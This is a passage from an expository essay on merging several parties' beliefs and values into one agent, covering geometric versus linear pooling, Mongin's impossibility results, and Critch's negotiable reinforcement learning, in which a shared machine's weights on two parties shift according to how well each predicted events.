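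If A drew a white ball, the number is even only if B drew one too, so A answers 0.1. If A drew a black ball, the number is even only if B also drew black, so A answers 0.9. B reasons in the same way, so each agent's answer reveals the colour of the ball that agent drew.

| Balls drawn | Answers | Average | What the merged agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both white | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | certainly even |
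| one of each | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | certainly odd |
| both black | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | certainly even |

When both balls are white, A and B each give an even number a probability of 0.1, so any weighted average of their answers is also 0.1. But the merged agent should be certain that the number is even. A and B started from the same prior and neither made a mistake.

The example also shows why Mongin gave up his own tentative principle that genuine unanimity binds the merged agent. Suppose A and B can choose between getting a quarter of the unit each if the number is odd and getting a quarter each if it is even. Both choose odd for the same reason. Under the principle, the merged agent should choose odd too, although it knows they would then get nothing.

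The problem arises because A and B have different private information and do not tell each other their probabilities. If each heard the other's answer of 0.1, each would work out that both balls were white and change their answer to 1. The merged agent could then adopt their shared belief.

Aumann's agreement theorem shows that if the parties to such an exchange started from the same prior and end up with common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities are equal. Let q be A's probability for the event and r be B's, and let M be the set of states that are still possible given everything that is common knowledge. M divides into pieces, one for each thing A might have observed. A's probability is q in every piece, since otherwise q would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event given M is an average of A's probabilities in these pieces, so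 it is also q. Dividing M according to what B might have observed shows that it is r as well, so q and r are equal.

In the urn example, answers of 0.1 and 0.9 cannot be common knowledge, because both parties change their answer to 0 after exchanging them once. But Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is a case in which the parties still share a belief that the merged agent should reject.

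The parties may not have pooled their evidence even when their answers are common knowledge. If half the balls were white, A and B would both answer 0.5 whatever they had drawn. Their answers would be equal, as the theorem requires, but neither would learn anything from the other's answer. The two balls together would settle the question, so A and B would need to tell each other what they drew.

Mongin and Pivato use the term "complementary ignorance" for agreement that depends on each party lacking the other's information, and they raise it as an objection to the restricted Pareto condition and to linear pooling. Pivato and Tchouante illustrate the problem with four regions of a triangle and three agents who have different priors. They note that the priors don't need to differ. In a simpler version, everyone initially gives four states probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A learns that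 the true state is 1 or 4, B learns that it is 2 or 4, and the merged agent learns that it is 3 or 4.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Merged agent | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Any two of them together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let act f give A and B a quarter each in states 1 to 3 and nothing in state 4, and let act g give them a quarter each only in state 4. Everyone gives f a 0.75 chance of paying, so A and B both prefer it. If the restricted condition covers preferences as well as indifference, it requires the merged agent to prefer f too. But the combined evidence of any two parties shows that the state is 4, in which only g pays. The weaker version, which applies only if the merged agent also shares the parties' probabilities, has the same result.

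Pivato and Tchouante add that the parties' beliefs already reveal their private information, because each party assigns probability zero to the states it has ruled out. Anyone who knows these beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition could combine the parties' information instead.

### Pooling before and after new evidence

Linear pooling can also cause problems when everyone has the same information. Suppose A gives a hypothesis H a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. Both then see evidence that they agree has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. By Bayes' rule, A's probability for H rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and B's rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

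| Procedure | Final probability of H |
|---|---|
| Average the priors equally, then update | 0.80 |
| Update each prior, then average equally | 0.64 |
| Pool geometrically, before or after updating | 0.80 |
| Update each prior, then average with weights of 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.80 |

The two results for equal averaging differ because A expected the evidence more than B did. If D is the evidence and vᵢ is the original weight on party i's beliefs, updating the linear pool gives

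p₀(H | D) = Σ vᵢ · pᵢ(D) · pᵢ(H | D) / Σ vᵢ · pᵢ(D)

This is an average of the updated beliefs, but it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to the evidence. A gave it 0.74 and B gave it 0.26, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.74. Averaging the updated beliefs equally leaves this out. (One can also shift the weights on the parties' utilities in this way, as the next section explains.)

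Geometric pooling is easiest to follow in odds. A's initial odds on H are 9 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so their geometric mean is even odds. The evidence is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false, so it multiplies each party's odds by four. The new odds are 36 and 4/9, and their geometric mean is 4, or a probability of 0.80. Pooling first and then multiplying by four gives the same result.

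A geometric pool needs only the parties' current beliefs, whereas a linear pool with shifting weights also needs a record of how well each party predicted past evidence. A merged agent that permanently replaces A and B does not need this record, because it can pool their priors once and then update the pooled prior. However, if the parties pool linearly with equal weights, the result still depends on when they merge. The merged agent's probability for H is 0.80 if they merge before the evidence arrives and 0.64 if they merge afterwards. If A benefits when the merged agent believes H, A will want to merge early and B may want to wait.

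Agents who continue to pool face a more serious problem. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates it with another duel. There are three possible states: the first gentleman would win because he is stronger, the second would win because he is stronger, or the second would win because he has a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second man gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5. The second man values winning at 1 and losing at 0, because he does not mind dying. Both value not fighting at 0. A group that averages their utilities therefore values the duel at 0.5 if the first man wins and at −2 if the second man wins. The two men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

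| How the group forms its beliefs | Value of the duel before | Value of the duel after |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the men's current beliefs each time | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Averages once, then updates | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Pools geometrically each time | −0.74 | 0.01 |

A group that averages afresh each time opposes the duel at first, but its beliefs imply that it should fight if it learns that there is no better weapon. When it learns this, it averages again and still refuses. Such a group cannot carry out its own plans. Dietrich points out that others can also offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose, or influence its decisions by delaying information.

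### Linear in values, geometric in beliefs

Dietrich proves that, under fairly weak conditions, only geometric pooling avoids this inconsistency. He considers rules that turn the parties' preferences into preferences for the merged agent, assuming that the parties and the merged agent all maximise expected utility. These rules must satisfy three conditions.

- Dynamic rationality: if everyone learns that an event has occurred, the merged agent's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
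- Minimal Pareto: if all parties have the same prior and are all indifferent between two acts, so is the merged agent.
- Continuity: if the parties' preferences approach a limit, the merged agent's preferences approach those that the rule assigns to that limit.

The theorem assumes that the parties' utilities are fixed and that the number of states is finite and not equal to two. The rule must work for all combinations of beliefs that leave at least one state possible for every party. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies the three conditions if and only if it has the form

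u₀(x) = Σ aᵢ · uᵢ(x), up to a constant

p₀(s) = k · Π pᵢ(s)^wᵢ

Π multiplies the parties' terms together, and k makes the probabilities sum to one. The belief weights wᵢ cannot be negative and must sum to one. The utility weights aᵢ can have any sign unless minimal Pareto also covers preferences.

The equation for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Evidence changes the parties' beliefs but not their values, so dynamic rationality implies that the merged agent's utility function cannot depend on those beliefs. It must therefore be the same as when the parties all share a prior, and in that case minimal Pareto makes it a weighted sum of their utility functions.

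Suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. Each party's new beliefs then depend only on its prior odds between s and t. By dynamic rationality, the merged agent's odds between s and t must be a function of the parties' odds between them. With a third state r, the odds of s against r are the odds of s against t multiplied by the odds of t against r. The function must therefore give the same result whether one multiplies the odds before or after applying it. The only continuous functions that do this are products of powers of the parties' odds, as in geometric pooling. Minimal Pareto requires the merged agent to adopt any prior that all the parties share, so the powers must sum to one.

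With only two states, there is no third state to compare, and linear pooling also satisfies the conditions. The theorem therefore does not apply to the split case if E and not-E are the only states.

If every party's belief weight is positive, geometric pooling also handles events that only one party has learned. A party that has ruled out a state gives it a probability of zero, so its pooled probability is also zero. In the example with four states, the geometric pool of A's and B's beliefs gives state 4 a probability of one, as it should. But if any party wrongly rules out the true state, the pool rules it out too, and no later evidence can restore it. Dietrich avoids this by assuming that no rational party rules out the true state.

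Geometric pooling can also solve the urn problem, but only if the states specify the colour of each ball. When both parties have drawn white, A knows that either both balls are white or only A's is, and B knows that either both are white or only B's is. The geometric pool gives positive probability only to the state they both consider possible, so an even number is certain. If "even" and "odd" are the only states, the geometric pool of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1, the same wrong answer as the linear pool.

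Less conclusive evidence raises the same issue. Suppose two doctors both begin with a probability of 0.5 for a diagnosis. Each runs a separate test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the diagnosis is correct as if it is wrong, which raises each doctor's probability to 0.8. Together, the tests justify odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. A geometric pool reaches 0.94 if the states include the test results, but only 0.8 if they just record whether the diagnosis is correct. Giving each doctor a weight of one, for a total of two, would produce 0.94 even with the simpler states. But it would also produce 0.94 if both doctors had seen the same test, and minimal Pareto rules this out.

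Unlike geometric pooling, linear pooling gives an event the same probability however one divides up the states. For example, if A gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, any linear pool gives the first state 0.5. The geometric pool with equal weights gives it 0.56, or 0.5 if one combines the other two states into one. Geometric pooling therefore violates the restricted Pareto condition, since the merged agent can disagree with a probability that all the parties share. Dietrich conjectures that no continuous rule can satisfy both that condition and dynamic rationality unless a single party determines the merged agent's beliefs.

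He argues that this advantage of linear pooling is smaller than it looks. When people become aware of new possibilities, they often revise their old probabilities too, so even a linear pool changes when the states become finer. This is a fair point about linear pooling, but anyone using a geometric pool still has to decide which states to include.

### Weighted sums that leave beliefs open

One response to the disagreement about pooling is to derive only the weighted sum of utilities and leave beliefs to other methods. Harsanyi's argument for the sum requires the parties to agree only on the odds of one source of uncertainty, such as his coin.

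Mongin and Pivato distinguish two sources of uncertainty, one on which all the parties have the same probabilities and one on which they may differ. In the split case, the agreed source could be a roulette wheel and the disputed source could be whether E occurs. They prove a theorem about a merged agent that maximises expected utility, satisfies ex post Pareto and respects unanimous preferences between bets on the wheel once everyone knows whether E has occurred. Such an agent maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and shares their probabilities for the wheel, but its probability for E can be unrelated to theirs.

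The condition does not apply to bets on E, so the merged agent does not have to respect A and B's spurious agreement or adopt a probability for E that they share only through complementary ignorance. But the analyst must identify the two sources in advance, and the theorem also requires that information about E not change anyone's preferences between bets on the wheel.

In Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022), the agents instead watch a random process over time. They disagree about the laws that govern it and update their beliefs as they observe more. His Pareto condition covers only unanimous preferences that remain stable in the long run. For example, if evidence about E eventually brought A's and B's probabilities close to 1, B would no longer want the bet, so their initial agreement would not count. The merged utility must again be a weighted sum. The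 agents' priors can differ widely, as long as they overlap somewhat in what they consider possible.

Pivato and Tchouante find a source of agreement that requires neither a wheel nor a learning process. Suppose A expects a quantity between 0 and 1 to be high, with probability density 2x at x, while B expects it to be low, with density 2(1 − x). They still nearly agree on the probabilities of the later digits in its decimal expansion.

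| Probability that the digit is even | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First decimal place | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second decimal place | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Third decimal place | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this effect to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it moves. The economist Mark Machina later applied it to decision-making and called it almost-objective uncertainty.

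Pivato and Tchouante build on it a Pareto condition for sequences of acts that depend on later and later digits, or on other events with this property. If every party eventually prefers one sequence to another by a margin that does not shrink to zero, the merged agent must not eventually have the opposite preference. If all the parties rank some pair of lotteries the same way, this condition holds if and only if the merged utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities with no negative weights. The merged agent can have any prior in the broad class of beliefs that agree about such events in the limit.

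Private information causes no difficulty here. If A learns that the quantity is above 0.5, her probabilities for the distant digits still approach the same limits. The digits only have to serve the purpose of Harsanyi's coin, which is to reveal how the merged agent must trade off A's utility against B's. It therefore matters little that no practical decision depends on the twentieth decimal place.

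Pivato and Tchouante offer a condition for beliefs that one can accept or reject independently. It is the condition on two-outcome acts that ruled out negative belief weights in the previous section. If the agents maximise expected utility and have atomless priors, this condition alone makes the merged prior a linear pool and does not restrict the merged utility. But it also applies to the choice between odd and even in the urn example, so it has the fault that Mongin found in his own principle.

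### What the freedom costs

The merged agent's prior does not affect how it divides the unit in the split case, but it matters a great deal in other decisions. For example, A and B both prefer getting a quarter each if E occurs to getting a quarter each with a 0.1 chance on a roulette wheel. A merged agent that gives E a probability of 0.05 prefers the wheel, and it can still satisfy all three of the Pareto conditions that leave beliefs open, even if it has no information that A and B lack. These conditions avoid spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance, but they also allow the merged agent to ignore agreement that involves neither.

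An epistemic rule has to fill this gap. In the urn example, the merged agent treats the parties' answers as evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

p₀(H | answers) ∝ p₀(H) · p₀(answers | H)

Treating the answers as evidence requires a model of how the parties arrived at them and a starting prior for H. The urn example provides both, because everyone knows the procedure and the proportion of white balls. If A and B have shared all their evidence and still give H probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their answers may contain no further information about H. The merged agent must then rely on its starting prior, but if it is built only from A and B, it has no prior apart from theirs. This approach therefore helps most when the parties disagree because they have different information, and least when they have different priors, which is also when talking is least likely to resolve the disagreement.

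The choice of prior matters less if more evidence will arrive before the merged agent has to act. If the agent sees three independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if H is true as if it is false, a starting probability of 0.1 rises to 0.88 and one of 0.9 rises to 0.998. There may be no such evidence for a decision about an unprecedented event.

In that case the prior can also favour one party over another. Suppose the merged agent must choose between an asset that pays A the whole unit if E occurs and one that pays B the whole unit if it does not. With equal weights, the assets are worth p₀ and 1 − p₀, so the merged agent chooses A's asset if it considers E more likely than not. A then has a stake in what the merged agent believes, even though the weights are equal. Pooling the two parties' priors with equal weights may be a fair compromise, but that is no reason to think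 the resulting probability is accurate.

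## Keeping each party's own beliefs and shifting the weights

The proposals in the last two sections weaken the Pareto condition so that the merged agent can have a single prior. The agent can instead maximise the sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. This satisfies every Pareto condition, but the agent then has no identifiable beliefs of its own.

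### What such an agent believes

In the split case with equal weights, this agent maximises the sum of 0.8√s + 0.2√(1 − s) and 0.2√t + 0.8√(1 − t), where s is A's share if E occurs and t is A's share if it does not. We can read this as one agent's expected utility by picking any prior for E strictly between 0 and 1 and dividing each part of the sum by the probability of its state.

| Prior for E | Utility if E occurs | Utility if E does not occur |
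|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4√s + √(1 − s) | 0.25√t + √(1 − t) |
| 0.5 | 1.6√s + 0.4√(1 − s) | 0.4√t + 1.6√(1 − t) |
| 0.8 | √s + 0.25√(1 − s) | √t + 4√(1 − t) |

All three rows describe the same choices, so the choices don't reveal what the agent believes about E. Mongin calls this way out of the impossibility "easy, but unimpressive". An insurer who wants to learn from a panel how likely a flood is wouldn't get a probability this way, but a machine that only has to act for A and B doesn't need a single probability for E.

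Mongin then asked whether the solution still works when each agent's probabilities are uniquely determined. He used a system that the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind published in 1983, which adds a hypothetical question. A's choices fit both a prior of 0.8 with square-root utility and a prior of 0.5 with prizes worth four times as much if E occurs. To tell these apart, we can ask A how it would choose if it gave E a probability of 0.5. If A would then be indifferent between winning a prize if E and winning the same prize if not-E, its utility does not depend on E, so its actual preference for winning the prize if E must come from its belief. If A would still prefer to win the prize if E, it values prizes more in that state. The system assumes that supposing a different probability does not change how an agent ranks outcomes within a state.

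Mongin admits that agents may find it meaningless to ask what they would prefer if they had someone else's probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze rejected the method because it relies on what people say rather than what they choose. Mongin used it anyway because he thought the alternatives solved only part of the problem, had the same difficulty, or departed further from standard Bayesian assumptions.

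### Where the impossibility returns

Suppose everyone, including the merged agent, answers the hypothetical question with the same supposed probabilities, and that Pareto indifference applies to the hypothetical preferences as well as the actual ones. Write vᵢ(s, x) for party i's utility from outcome x in state s, with the utility of one reference outcome set to 0 in every state. As in the proof of Mongin's theorem, consider acts that give x in one state and the reference outcome in all others. The actual preferences give

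p₀(s) · v₀(s, x) = Σ aᵢ · pᵢ(s) · vᵢ(s, x)

In the hypothetical preferences everyone has the same probability for s, so it cancels:

v₀(s, x) = Σ bᵢ · vᵢ(s, x)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Σ [bᵢ · p₀(s) − aᵢ · pᵢ(s)] · vᵢ(s, x) = 0

If the parties' utilities in state s are affinely independent, every bracket must be zero. Across the states where this holds, the merged agent's probabilities are then proportional to those of any party whose weights aᵢ and bᵢ are both non-zero, so that party dictates the states' relative probabilities. Under strong Pareto all the weights are positive, so all the parties must already agree on these relative probabilities.

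In the split case, if everyone supposes that E has a probability of 0.5, the merged agent must weigh A's utility against B's in the same proportion whether or not E occurs. But in its actual choices, it gives A four times B's weight if E occurs and a quarter of B's weight if E does not. Changing the merged agent's prior multiplies both weights in a state by the same factor, so it can't change the proportion between them.

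Mongin proves the result for parts of the state space because affine independence in every state would be too much to assume. He imagines two holidaymakers. In good weather, one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and is indifferent between a picnic and a swim. The other is indifferent between climbing and canoeing but not between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. Their utilities are independent only in good weather, so the theorem does not constrain how the merged agent weighs the bad-weather states.

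A similar result produces a dictator over utilities. It applies to any set of states, such as "excellent weather" and "fair weather", within which nobody's ranking of outcomes changes and the parties' probabilities are linearly independent. Mongin notes that these two requirements are in tension, because a small set of states makes stable rankings more plausible but independent probabilities less plausible.

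With three or more parties, some compromises also remain possible. In one of Mongin's examples there are three states, and each party rules out a different one and considers the other two equally likely. The merged agent gives every state a probability of 1/3, doesn't copy any party's utility, and satisfies Pareto indifference for both the actual and the hypothetical preferences. This works because the parties' utilities are linearly dependent in every state. Mongin places his results halfway between the paradox fully returning and disappearing.

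A defender of the weighted sum can reject the hypothetical question for the merged agent while accepting it for A and B. The merged agent gives A more weight in the state where E occurs, but only because A considers E likely and B does not. If both had given E a probability of 0.5, it would have weighted them equally in both states. Its ranking of outcomes within a state therefore depends on the parties' beliefs, so we cannot suppose different beliefs and keep that ranking fixed. This makes the merged agent's "utility" look more like the terms of a bargain between A and B than a taste.

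### Two parties build one machine

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations considering a joint AI system, who are deciding whether to build one machine to act for both. The machine will make a series of observations and take an action after each. Before they build it, the parties agree on a policy, a rule specifying the machine's action after every possible history of observations and actions. Each party has its own utility function and its own model of how the world will respond to the machine.

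Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's current beliefs. Each has heard what the other thinks and does not want to revise its own beliefs further. By Aumann's theorem, parties who started from the same prior would already agree, so Critch's result matters mainly for parties who started from different priors.

A policy is Pareto optimal, in the sense he uses, if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and summing to one, for which it maximises

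w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility from the policy under the first party's own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second party.

In the geometric proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities. The machine can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies and then follow the chosen one throughout, so every point on the line between two attainable points is also attainable. The attainable points therefore form a convex shape. A policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape if no other policy is better for both parties. Every point on that edge has a straight line through it that keeps the whole shape on one side, and the slope of this line gives the weights.

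Critch reaches this sum from weaker assumptions than Mongin did. Mongin assumed that the merged agent ranks all acts by some expected utility and respects every unanimous preference. Critch assumes only that the parties don't choose a policy when both would prefer another.

### How the weights change

The sum ranks whole policies, which are chosen before the machine has observed anything. Critch combines the two parties' models into one to work out what the sum implies once the machine has observed something.

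The sum above, w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂], is a policy's expected utility in an imaginary world where a coin toss decides which party's model and utility apply. The coin is tossed before anything else happens, and the machine never sees the result. With probability w₁ it lands on side 1, the world behaves as the first party believes, and the machine's utility is the first party's. With probability w₂ it lands on side 2, and the second party's model and utility apply. The Pareto optimal policies are therefore the ones that a single expected utility maximiser would choose if it were uncertain how the coin had landed.

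Such an agent learns about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin landed on side 1 is proportional to w₁ multiplied by the probability that the first party's model gave to the observations. After observations o and actions a, the machine therefore chooses its next action to maximise

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

P₁(o | a) is the probability that the first party gave to seeing o if the machine did a. The machine's own actions do not count as evidence for either party. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the first party's expected utility given that history, assuming the machine also follows the rule at every later step. One can therefore calculate the policy backwards from the last action.

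Under this formula, unlike Harsanyi's, the machine evaluates each party's utility with that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If the parties share their beliefs, P₁(o | a) and P₂(o | a) are always equal, so the weights stay in the same proportion and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Suppose the machine in the split case starts with equal weights and, before dividing the unit, learns whether E occurred. If E occurs, the weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and if it does not, they are reversed. A's share is again 16/17 if E occurs and 1/17 if it does not, and each party's expected utility is 0.825. To see how the weights would move over a longer period, suppose the machine observes several independent events before dividing the unit, and A gives each a probability of 0.8 while B gives each 0.2.

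| What the machine has observed | Weights (A : B) | A's share if the machine divides the unit now |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| one event occurred | 4 : 1 | 0.94 |
| one occurred, one did not | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| two occurred | 16 : 1 | 0.996 |
| three occurred | 64 : 1 | 0.9998 |

The weights on A and B change just as the weights in a linear pool do when it is updated on evidence. In Critch's imaginary world, E has the same probability as in the linear pool, which is 0.5 with equal weights. But after E occurs, a pooled prior gives more influence only to A's beliefs, whereas Critch's machine also gives more to A's interests.

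Critch finds this "a little counterintuitive". He points out that the coin links a claim about how the world works to a claim about which utility function is correct, which many people would call a category mistake. He also suggests that a person who implicitly follows a compromise between several outlooks might experience such a shift as discovering the answer to a moral question. A plainer explanation is that the machine is settling a bet in which B agreed to a smaller share if E occurred in return for a larger one if it did not.

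### The cake and the frozen lake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the bet with a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If their robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

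No robot with fixed weights can match this, even if it uses each party's own beliefs. Suppose it gives Alice weight r and Bob weight 1 − r.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | What Alice and Bob expect |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | gives Bob everything | 0 and 30 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | splits the cake | 20 and 20 |
| above 2/3 | gives Alice everything | 30 and 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could choose between them by the cake's colour, but one party would still expect at most 20. So the weights must change when the robot sees the cake.

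The example also shows that any disagreement about what the machine will observe can shift the weights, even if the observation matters little in itself. Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone who holds the stakes when two friends bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The stakeholder needs to know the year to pay the winner, though it affects no other decision. In Critch's earlier version of the story, the parties agree about the cake and disagree only about the tint it will have in the robot's camera.

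Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, programmed such an agent. It moves around a grid representing a frozen lake and can see where it is. The first party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 chance of failing, in which case the agent slides to an unintended neighbouring square. Desai and colleagues calculated the agent's policy in advance with a standard approximation method, then ran the agent in two worlds.

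In the world where every move succeeds, the agent first heads for goal 2. Each successful move multiplies the ratio of the second party's weight to the first's by 0.8. After eight successes the ratio has fallen to about 17 per cent of its original value, and at the ninth frame the agent turns towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move fails. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight drops permanently to zero and the agent goes to goal 2. A party that claims to be certain of something can therefore lose all its influence after one observation.

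Desai and colleagues also examined how the agreement would look to the losing party during the journey. At each step they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in that party's own model and averaged the reward to get a forecast. In the first world, the second party's forecast stays high until the agent turns at the ninth frame, then falls sharply. In the second world, the first party's forecast collapses after the first move. The second party has no reason to conclude that its model was wrong, since its model gives eight successes in a row a 17 per cent chance, but it can blame bad luck and still see that the agent has stopped working for it.

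In the published NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer asked for more experiments and another objected that the agent does no reinforcement learning, because it has both models from the start. These are fair criticisms of the simulation, but they don't affect the recursion, which is a theorem. The simulation is more useful for what it shows about the losing party.

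### The defence from consent

Any other policy is either Pareto optimal too or has an alternative that both parties would rather sign. In the split case, both parties expect more from Critch's machine than from an even split. Nobody has to persuade A that E is less likely than it thinks, or find a neutral prior. A and B each risk their own share on their own judgement, as they may with any other property. Nehring's defences of the Pareto condition for people who risk their own money apply here unchanged.

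A machine that refuses the bet may not prevent it either. If the machine always divides the unit evenly, A and B can privately agree that B will give A 0.44 of the unit if E occurs and A will give B 0.44 if it does not. This gives them the same shares as Critch's policy. A machine with a single prior can prevent this only if the parties cannot trade after it divides the unit.

Critch argues mainly on practical grounds that if a shared machine is unattractive, the parties will build separate ones. Between two nations, this could become an arms race in which neither has time to make its system safe. Critch and Russell also mention office software that a team controls and household robots that a family shares. People will choose these over machines of their own only if they expect to gain.

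The theorem leaves the initial weights open. Even a policy that serves A and ignores B is Pareto optimal, with a weight of zero on B. Critch therefore expects the parties to bargain over the initial weights, and each will compare the result with what it could get alone. Suppose that without an agreement each party would get a quarter of the unit, worth 0.5. If the initial weights favour A by 9 to 1, B expects only 0.33 from the policy and should refuse. One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient but unfair one. That preference is a reason to choose the weights carefully, but it is an objection to the whole approach only if the parties also consider betting unfair.

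The machine also needs to know what the parties believe, and they may not want to tell it. In the split case the rule can reward lying, although another reviewer thought it would reward honesty because a party gains influence when its model predicts the observations well. Suppose the initial weights are equal, B reports its belief truthfully, and A claims to give E a probability of only 0.54. A then receives 0.88 of the unit if E occurs and 0.25 if it does not, instead of 0.94 and 0.06. Under its real belief, A expects 0.85 from lying and 0.825 from telling the truth, while B's expectation drops to 0.76. A gives up little in the state it considers likely, because B has so small a claim there, and gains a lot in the other state. Critch avoids this problem by assuming that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, but he lists honest reporting as an open problem.

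Critch also raises the issue of private evidence. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, Alice should learn from his beliefs before she bets against them. Critch suggests that she might offer Bob a larger weight in exchange for the information. Without such an exchange, the machine will follow any preference the parties share, even one that their combined evidence would overturn.

### Bets that cannot both be good

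A and B both expect to gain from the policy, but they can't both be right about E. Gilboa and colleagues say we should be troubled by a financial intermediary who can balance his books only because the people on either side of his trades hold different beliefs. Critch's machine is an intermediary of this kind. The more it observes before it divides the unit, the wider the gap between what the parties expect and what they can jointly get. The events in the table are again independent, and A gives each a probability of 0.8 while B gives each 0.2.

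| Events observed before dividing | Utility each party expects | Sum of the two expectations | Average total utility if either party is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.11 |

After many such events, each party expects to receive nearly everything, and one of them will receive nearly nothing.

The objection to the policy doesn't depend on adding up the two parties' utilities, as the last column does. If A and B shared any probability for E strictly between 0 and 1, both would prefer some fixed division to the policy, as with the original bet on E. A defender could reply that neither party agreed to maximise the total, and that the policy never wastes any of the unit, so once everyone knows whether E occurred, no other division would be better for both. Both points are compatible with the objection,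 which concerns what A and B would prefer before they know whether E occurred.

Mongin's version of the objection is that the Pareto condition treats people as sovereign over facts as well as values. He thinks sovereignty makes sense for values, but logic and evidence can show a factual judgement to be wrong. When the merged agent respects people's preference for a bet, it therefore defers to them on facts, where they have no special authority.

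One reply is that the machine uses A's view of E only to work out which agreements A would sign, as any negotiator must, without accepting that view as true. It also tests the parties' opinions against the evidence, and the less accurate party loses influence. But that party's mistake reduces its share of the unit, whereas an ordinary correction would only have changed its beliefs. The reply therefore works only if A and B actually accepted those terms. For an observer who asks what would be best for them, B's false belief about E is no reason to care less about B.

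The duel is the hardest case. Both gentlemen want to fight, so the machine chooses the duel whatever weights it uses. Its only justification is that the gentlemen agree, and Gilboa and colleagues object to using their agreement as a justification.

If the machine had more options, it would look for something better than the duel. Suppose a match with blunt swords would also show who is the better fighter, and would be worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Each gentleman is 90 per cent sure of winning, so he would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice what he expects from the duel, and the duel would no longer be Pareto optimal. Many harmful bets have a less harmful substitute like this, and a machine that considers all possible agreements will find it. But if the only choice is between the duel and no duel, a defender has to accept the duel or limit what people may consent to. Such a limit gives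 up the full Pareto condition for at least some acts.

### When the loser wants out

After E occurs, B has 1/17 of the unit, worth 0.24. Before the event B expected 0.825, and an even split would have given it 0.71. If B can still leave the agreement or interfere with the machine, it now has a reason to. Critch and Russell say the bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to keep the contract after the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues raise the same concern about their losing party but do not solve the problem. The theorem does not address it either, because the theorem assumes the policy is fixed once the parties have signed.

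One remedy is to make the bets smaller. Suppose that either party could leave with a quarter of the unit once both know whether E occurred. The machine must then leave each party with at least that much, so the largest bet it can settle gives A three quarters if E occurs and one quarter if it does not. Each party expects 0.793 from this policy, which is less than the 0.825 without this limit but well above the 0.707 from an even split, so the parties keep most of the gain from betting. The weights no longer follow Critch's recursion exactly, because the machine stops shifting them when the losing party would otherwise leave.

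If the machine holds the whole unit and nobody can take it back, B cannot leave and the original policy is feasible. If B complains, one can reply that we don't usually return the stake to someone who has lost a bet. This reply is convincing when B is one person who understood the terms, but weaker when B speaks for others. Critch's leading example is an agreement between two nations, in which governments would stake their citizens' interests on official forecasts that many of them do not share. Like Nehring's trustees, the governments cannot appeal to a right to make their own mistakes. If a government's forecast is wrong, the machine will give less weight to everyone in the country, including people who predicted correctly and people who were not yet born when the government signed.

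## Giving the merged agent a set of priors

Critch's machine respects every unanimous preference, but it has no identifiable belief about E. A merged agent could instead hold a set of priors whose spread represents the parties' disagreement. In the split case, it would treat every probability for E from B's 0.2 to A's 0.8 as plausible.

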